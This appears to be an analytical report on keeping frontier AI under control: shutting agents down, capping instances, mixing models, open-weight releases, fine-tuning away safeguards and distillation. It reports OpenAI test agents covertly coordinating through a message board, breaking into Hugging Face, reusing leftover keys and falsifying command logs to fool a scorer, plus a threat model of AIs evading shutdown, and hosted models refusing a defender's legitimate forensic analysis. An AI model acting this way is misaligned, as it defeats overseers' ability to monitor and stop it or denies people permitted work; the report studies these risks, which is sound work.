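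OpenAI did not recognise in time that it needed to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier round of the same test, and staff found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. When the service broke down a week later, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The agents built a new board the day after testing resumed.

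OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and a week after it ended. It then stopped the tests and later paused some of its other work. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. But on 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint from that family, which had been running with little traffic. A company that wants to shut down a model therefore needs an accurate record of where it is running, as well as where its weights are stored.

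Ending a session also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to remove the keys and code as well as stop the earlier agents.

Karnofsky expects that switching AI systems off will work less well as they become more capable. He imagines a large population of AIs working together against humans, and accepts that the threat of shutdown would hinder them. But he thinks they could probably find safe places to run, for instance by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them. They could also falsify what their operators see, so they appear to be doing their assigned work. His argument assumes that the AIs share a hostile aim and can plan as well as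 people.

The agents in the July incident did not have such an aim, but they learned to falsify some records. Wijk and colleagues found altered records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors used separate logs. A developer that relies on switching agents off needs at least one record that the agents can't reach.

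### What a cap on instances would change

A cap on instances would limit how many attempts a model can make at a hard problem at the same time. It would limit the total amount of work less than it appears to, because a developer can make each instance faster. Dean compares two ways of using the same 1,000 chips:

| Arrangement | Instances | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
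|---|---|---|---|
| As many instances as fit in memory | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| A few fast instances | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Based on multiplying Dean's figures, a cap of 1,000 instances would reduce total output by about 93%, but each instance would run 30 times as fast. The cap would slow down a harmful project made up of many separate attempts, but it could speed up one made up of a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Capping computing power or the number of tokens would be a better way to limit the amount of work, though it would also reduce useful output.

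A cap would have had to be very low to prevent the message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, but the first 53 were enough to establish it within three hours. A developer could accept a limit of a few dozen agents for a dangerous security test, but not for a service with millions of customers. Limiting how many agents can reach one another would be more practical. A developer could run 50,000 agents in a thousand groups of 50, with no shared service between the groups. OpenAI had intended to isolate every agent, which is even stricter, but the isolation failed. A cap on the total number would still have held, provided that the agents couldn't tamper with the system that enforced it. Using both a cap and isolation therefore makes sense for the most dangerous tests.

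Limiting how long each agent can work might help as much as limiting the number of agents. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer on a task were more likely to use the message board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy, to measure the most that the models could do. Shorter runs would have made the test less informative about that maximum.

A cap on the number of instances would not remove the flaws they share. A thousand instances with the same blind spot would make fewer mistakes in total than a million, but they would be no better at catching each other's mistakes.

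### What a mix of models would change

Using different models addresses the shared flaws more directly. If one model writes code and another reviews it, the second may catch faults that no instance of the first would recognise. The measurements of shared errors suggest that the gain is real but smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Two models may be safer than one if they check each other, but they can also combine their strengths if they cooperate on a harmful plan.

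The mix of models in the Hugging Face incident did not prevent the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the same message board as the research model's agents, and one of them repeated a method of running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The incident is weak evidence against mixing models in general, because the same company trained both models and neither had the job of supervising the other.

The investigation had the same problem. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 using GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. They couldn't use the research model. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. They noticed no deliberate deception, but weren't confident they would have detected it. A model from another developer might have had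 different biases, though the investigators would still have had to check its work.

Instances of one model can also behave very differently if the developer changes their instructions and the software around them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models would break into systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also tested having a separate model review an agent's risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. These preliminary results, which come from the company itself, suggest that a reviewer with a different job can catch many dangerous actions even if it shares some of the agent's weaknesses.

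Using several different models instead of one also creates more work for the developer, who must test each model for safety and protect each set of weights from theft.

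## Giving the weights to others

A developer can switch off its own instances, but not those that run on other people's copies. It can at least bind a few partners by contract if it gives them the weights, but publishing the weights gives up control to people it will never hear of.

### What the developer gives up

Customers of a hosted model send every request through a service that the developer controls, so the developer can identify them, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic discovered people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer, so it can't do any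 of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside researchers also struggle to find out how people use such models. That makes it harder to learn whether a release did more harm than good.

The developer also loses control of the filters around the model. Companies that host a model usually run separate programs that scan requests and replies and block dangerous ones. They can publish these filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

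Finally, the developer can no longer withdraw or repair the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't make anyone switch. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer also can't shut down the systems that others build on its weights, whether it published the weights or a thief leaked them.

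Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. One group may retrain a published model, a second may compress it and a third may sell access to the result, each in a different country. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and that it would be hard to establish who was to blame.

A few techniques might let outsiders run part of a model while the developer keeps some control. In split deployment, users hold some of the model's layers and the developer's server holds the rest. The two sides must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also lock the model to special hardware, which few users have, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. In practice, such encryption can handle only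 models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Casper and colleagues consider these techniques possible steps toward a full release, and don't claim that any is ready for frontier models.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Some safeguards are part of the weights and remain after a release. For example, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But people who have the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples, and this can teach it to stop refusing.

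According to Casper and colleagues, people have consistently undone the best current safety training within dozens of steps of fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. Researchers have designed methods to resist this, and often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

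Most people who want an unguarded model don't have to do this work themselves. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop refusing requests, and found more than 8,000. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. Many of the 8,000 are probably variants of the same few models, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them for harm.

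A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about topics useful for biological weapons from the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but they could still answer dangerous questions when somebody supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. This gap is serious because many current systems can search the web.

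Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that filtering lasts better when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove a narrow topic or try to prevent a general tendency, such as complying with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried filtering on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

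In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training and did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores. They also apply only to the model as Moonshot trained it, and anyone with the weights could train it further on the missing data.

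A newer method would spare developers from training a separate filtered model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model learned from virology text, for instance, the training program mostly adjusted the virology module and often left the general weights unchanged. Deleting the module removed the model's knowledge of the subject almost as well as never training on it, and the removal held up when the researchers fine-tuned the model on dangerous data. A developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the full version to vetted laboratories as a service. But the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated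 on it, has not used it in its products.

The safeguards on hosted models fail too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. But hosted safeguards can improve quickly. For some kinds of request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. The main advantage of hosting is that once somebody finds a weakness, the developer can fix it for all users.

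To learn what others could do with the weights, a developer has to try removing the model's safeguards before release. Testing the finished model only shows how it behaves for users who don't modify it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to remove safeguards through hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Waiting as a decision

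A developer that waits can still publish next month, while one that publishes can't take the model back. This is the basic argument for testing first. The *Standards Profile* advises developers to offer a model as a closed service before releasing the weights, and to go further only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period. It doesn't say how long is sufficient. A simple model can help to weigh the delay against the danger:

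- B is the benefit of releasing the weights.
- b is the benefit lost for each month of delay.
- m is the number of months of testing.
- q is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has discovered.
- d is the chance that testing finds this ability if it exists.
- H is the harm the ability would cause after a release.
- s is the chance that a rival's model causes the same harm anyway.

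If the developer releases at once, the expected result is B − qH. If it waits, testing finds a dangerous ability with probability qd, and the developer keeps the weights. It then gets no benefit from the release, and a rival may still cause the harm, which costs sH on average. Otherwise the developer releases after m months and gains B − mb. There is still a chance of q(1 − d) that the tests missed a dangerous ability. The expected result of waiting is therefore:

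(1 − qd)(B − mb) − q(1 − d)H − qdsH

Subtracting B − qH shows that waiting is better when

qd(H(1 − s) − B) > (1 − qd)mb

The left side is the expected gain from stopping a dangerous release, minus the benefit the developer gives up. The right side is the expected loss from a delay that reveals no danger.

Suppose that B = 100, b = 2, m = 3, q = 0.05, d = 0.6 and H = 1000. All of these values are invented. The chance that testing finds a dangerous ability is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, and the cost of a fruitless delay is 0.97 × 6 = 5.8. The result depends heavily on the rivals:

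| Chance that a rival causes the harm anyway (s) | Gain from stopping a dangerous release | Cost of a fruitless delay | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 5.8 | about 21 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5.8 | about 6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.8 | about −3 |

With these values, waiting stops being worthwhile when s exceeds about 0.71. If no rival would cause the harm, waiting is worthwhile even when the chance of a hidden danger is a little over 1%. If s is 0.8, that chance has to be above 9% for waiting to be worthwhile.

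Longer testing can reduce the net gain. If another three months raised the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.7, the net gain at s = 0 would fall slightly, from 21.2 to 19.9. Reducing the loss from the delay can help more. If customers could use the model through a hosted service during the tests, b might fall from 2 to 1, and waiting would then roughly break even at s = 0.8.

The model leaves out several things that favour waiting. It treats harm from a rival as equally bad whenever it happens, though a year's delay would give defenders a year to prepare. It also assumes that a developer who finds a dangerous ability can only abandon the release, but the developer could warn the people at risk, or remove the ability and publish a safer version. And it adds up everyone's gains and losses, while a company deciding for itself receives part of the benefit and bears little of the harm, which gives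 it a reason to release too early.

Other omitted factors favor an earlier release. Releasing the weights may prevent harm by giving defenders a useful tool. Delay may also sharply reduce the value of the release if a rival publishes a better model during the tests, since few people would then want the older one.

The value of d is probably the easiest to overestimate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Holders can also give a published model tools or training that did not exist when the developer tested it, which may add abilities that no amount of earlier testing could have found.

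### What a release adds to existing means

The chance s in the waiting model roughly accounts for what rivals might do. The marginal-risk test is broader. Like the Stanford and Princeton brief on open weights, it focuses on what a release adds to the means attackers already have. According to the *Framework*, an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

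An experiment by AISI shows one way to measure such an addition. People without a scientific background tried to write a workable plan for a virology procedure, some with frontier AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. But a developer about to publish a model would need to compare it with the best model people can already download, rather than with the internet alone, and the difference might be much smaller.

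OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. Despite the similar scores, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new capabilities, and the company went ahead.

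The choice of baseline can also change the answer. A closed model and an open one may know equally much about viruses, but only the closed one comes with monitoring. Comparing their knowledge alone would miss this main difference. The baseline also changes with every release. If ten developers each publish a model that makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, each can call its addition small, yet together they make the attack about 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The test is useful for judging one release, but someone also has to track the total increase.

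Developers of closed models use the marginal-risk argument too. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web compared this with the case for open weights, since in both cases a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. Anthropic's argument only partly applies to open weights, though, because a developer can monitor and withdraw a hosted model but not weights it has released.

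### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 started a public dispute over these questions. The model was close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, according to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, but Anthropic did not sign.

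Much of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also argue for open models on safety grounds. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that a wide community of researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, as has happened with open-source software. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

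Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had made a similar case three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that experts of many kinds could find threats that a handful of company employees would miss. He also feared that restrictions would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the models. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

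Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thought open models could pose a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models are more dangerous.

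Both sides had a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are true.

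The comparison with open-source software supports the letter only in part, because openness is better for finding a model's flaws than for removing them from use. When a programmer finds a flaw in open-source code, others can read the faulty lines, correct them and distribute an update. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, though outsiders can find dangerous behaviour through experiments. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But correcting a flaw usually requires more training, and people who prefer the flawed version can keep it.

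The signatories conceded that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Amodei accepted that open models widen access and strengthen competition. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much evidence should come before a release. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This works well for a hosted model, because the developer can respond once a harm appears, but published weights can't be withdrawn after the harm has been demonstrated. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem, but it depends on tests that can find the danger, and he accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective.

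Some observers thought Kimi K3 was not dangerous enough to justify the alarm. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* judged it far weaker than the best closed models at finding security flaws. The column argues that enforcing a ban would be futile and recommends preparing for a time when anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards. This is sensible advice even for people who support limits, because a developer that holds back its own weights can't stop others from publishing theirs.

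### What happened when Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

A recent incident supported the letter's argument about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried frontier models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

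Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. It reports that using the model cut work that would usually take days to hours. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the records never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and check such a model before they need it.

This is good evidence that open weights can help a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, because it is one case described by a company whose business depends on open models. Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

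The provider of a closed model could also have solved part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face could then have done its analysis without public weights, but it would have needed advance approval and had to send sensitive data to another company. An organisation that can't share its data has few alternatives to running a model on its own machines. Withholding open weights would not have prevented this attack, because the attackers ran on OpenAI's closed models.

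### What would settle whether attackers or defenders gain more

Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply measures the balance between attack and defence. Better evidence would have to cover both, and the balance may differ between fields.

Researchers could start by extending AISI's experiment. They could take four similar groups of people and give one the internet alone, one the best existing open model, one a hosted model with its safeguards on, and one the new model with its safeguards removed. Each group would attempt a harmless stand-in for an attack, and the new model's marginal risk would be how much better the last group did than the best of the others. They would then repeat the experiment with a defensive task, such as finding and repairing flaws in a company's software. The case for release would be strong if the new model helped defenders much more than a vetted hosted service would,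 and helped attackers barely more than the tools they already had.

In computer security, speed matters as much as skill. Suppose a new model lets attackers turn a software flaw into a working attack in two days, while defenders with the same model need 30 days to find the flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. If both get the model on the same day, the software is exposed for 28 days, so a 28-day head start for trusted defenders would close the gap. These figures are invented, but companies could measure the real ones, especially for old systems that few people maintain. If installing fixes is the slowest step, giving defenders a better model would help less than assumed in the letter.

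Records of real attacks would be even more useful. Investigators would need to know how often attackers used open models, how often they got past the safeguards of hosted ones, and whether they could have done the same without either. This is hard to find out because nobody monitors downloaded models centrally. Comparing two sets of weights can show whether one model descends from the other, but an investigator often has only the traces of an attack, not the attacker's files. A shortage of recorded attacks with open models would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

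In biology, researchers can't test the whole sequence of attack and defence. They can measure separate steps, such as how much a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory work, and compare this with how long it takes to develop, produce and distribute a vaccine. If Amodei is right that defence takes years, a head start of a few weeks for defenders would achieve little. A developer would then have to keep the dangerous ability out of the published weights, or withhold the weights until defences caught up.

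## Imitation and independent rebuilding by rivals

Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, rivals can catch up by training on its model's outputs (distillation) or by building a comparable model independently. Withholding the model achieves far less if rivals would catch up within months than if they would need years.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. A company that wanted to improve its model's programming through distillation would take four steps:

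1. Get access to the teacher, usually by paying for the same service as other customers.
2. Send it a large number of programming tasks.
3. Collect the answers and throw out the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run.
4. Train the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

The last step goes through each answer token by token. At every point the student assigns a probability p to the token that the teacher actually wrote next, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

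−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

This sum is large when the student gives the teacher's tokens low probabilities, and approaches zero as the probabilities approach 100%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for this practice. In the original technique, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but customers of a hosted model usually see only the finished text.

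A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student model's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, and so used it as a scoring system for reinforcement learning (training that reinforces a model's better attempts at tasks). Anthropic says DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. A student can learn more from worked reasoning than from the answer alone.

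### What distillation transfers and what it misses

DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of maths problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
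| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Middle-sized student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but lost almost two thirds of it on AIME. The savings in computation also depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training computation needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce computation several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, so distillation would narrow a gap of that size but not close it.

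Student models, which are trained on another model's answers, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts, and their developers may have tuned them to particular tests. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that to reason well in many settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error. A company can't obtain all of that by collecting answers.

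### Detecting and limiting it

A single request in a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests automatically, to look for such patterns. It also shares technical evidence with other developers and has tightened checks on the types of account that distillers exploit most.

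Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's later defences seem to have worked better. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. Epoch AI says that developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than enough for a distillation like R1's, but a 99% cut would have left only 1 billion.

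Sources cited by IBTimes UK also said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, protecting a model may mostly change which model rivals learn from. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct collection.

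The surest defence is to keep the strongest model for internal use or selected customers. Epoch AI notes that this would make it hard for rivals to keep up through distillation, but the developer would give up much of the income from the model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it linked the accounts to the companies using network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

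Anthropic then made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers. It said that people affiliated with the company had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to ThePrint, and had named seven Chinese labs in all. The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures may include some of the same exchanges.

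The National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. The news site The Information later reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models. That report relied on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK found no public technical records to support it.

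The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot, without offering public proof, of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. According to the blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model. This is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it used them to improve a nearly finished model, because adding distilled answers late in training takes much less data and time than training from scratch.

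Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote the article.

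Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the accusers hold the account records and haven't published them. Even if the counts of exchanges are right, they don't show how much a model improved. Anthropic says the rapid advances of these Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry.

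### Where legitimate use ends

Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate and widely used method, and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The July open letter on Microsoft's website, which OpenAI also signed, defends the practice as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial rules to address "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". In his reply, Amodei agreed with them on this point.

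There is no agreement on which efforts to imitate a model are unlawful. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times in November 2026, says that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, but breaking a contract is not theft. Opening accounts under false identities is easier to condemn, and Anthropic emphasises it in its accusations. It would be harder to condemn a company that paid openly for its account and then trained a rival model on the answers.

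The two governments also disagree about when distillation is theft. In July the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against theft, but they promised nothing concrete. By September China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese firms and universities widely use American models to prepare training data. Some of this is ordinary research, so a broad ban would affect many people who never opened a false account.

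### Rebuilding without the original

Even perfect protection against distillation would not stop a rival from training a similar model independently. The first developer can make this easier by showing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computation.

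Rivals still have to work out which methods succeed. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves, even though they can watch the leaders. If a training run takes three months, even a rival that knew exactly what to do on the day of a release would finish three months later.

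Improvements in algorithms and data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach any given level. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3 to 60 times a year. One puts it at about 3, another at about 6, and the most dramatic at 16 to 60. If the price of computing stays the same and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, a run that costs C today will cost C ÷ rᵗ after t years. For a run that costs $100 million:

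| Yearly reduction | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 7 months |

The estimates matter to anyone who hopes that cost will keep a dangerous model out of most people's reach. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, only a well-funded company could repeat the run after two years, while at a factor of 60 a hobbyist could. The highest rates are probably more believable for particular tests than for a model's whole range of abilities, because the savings from distillation differ so much between MATH and GPQA. Distillation may also exaggerate the fall in cost, because the student's training cost leaves out what someone else paid to train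 the teacher. The table also covers only the final run, not the experiments that come before it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Between 2023 and 2025, the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. Since January 2026, the average lag behind closed models has been four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For an average like this, one extra month is too small a change to establish that open models are falling further behind.

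The lag is much shorter than the fall in required computation alone would produce. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, against GPT-5's 150. If the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would have to wait 15 to 25 months to catch up. Moonshot may have had better methods than the average developer, or the fastest estimates of that fall may be right. It has also been accused of distillation.

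In computer security, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says that its results don't apply to abilities outside computer security.

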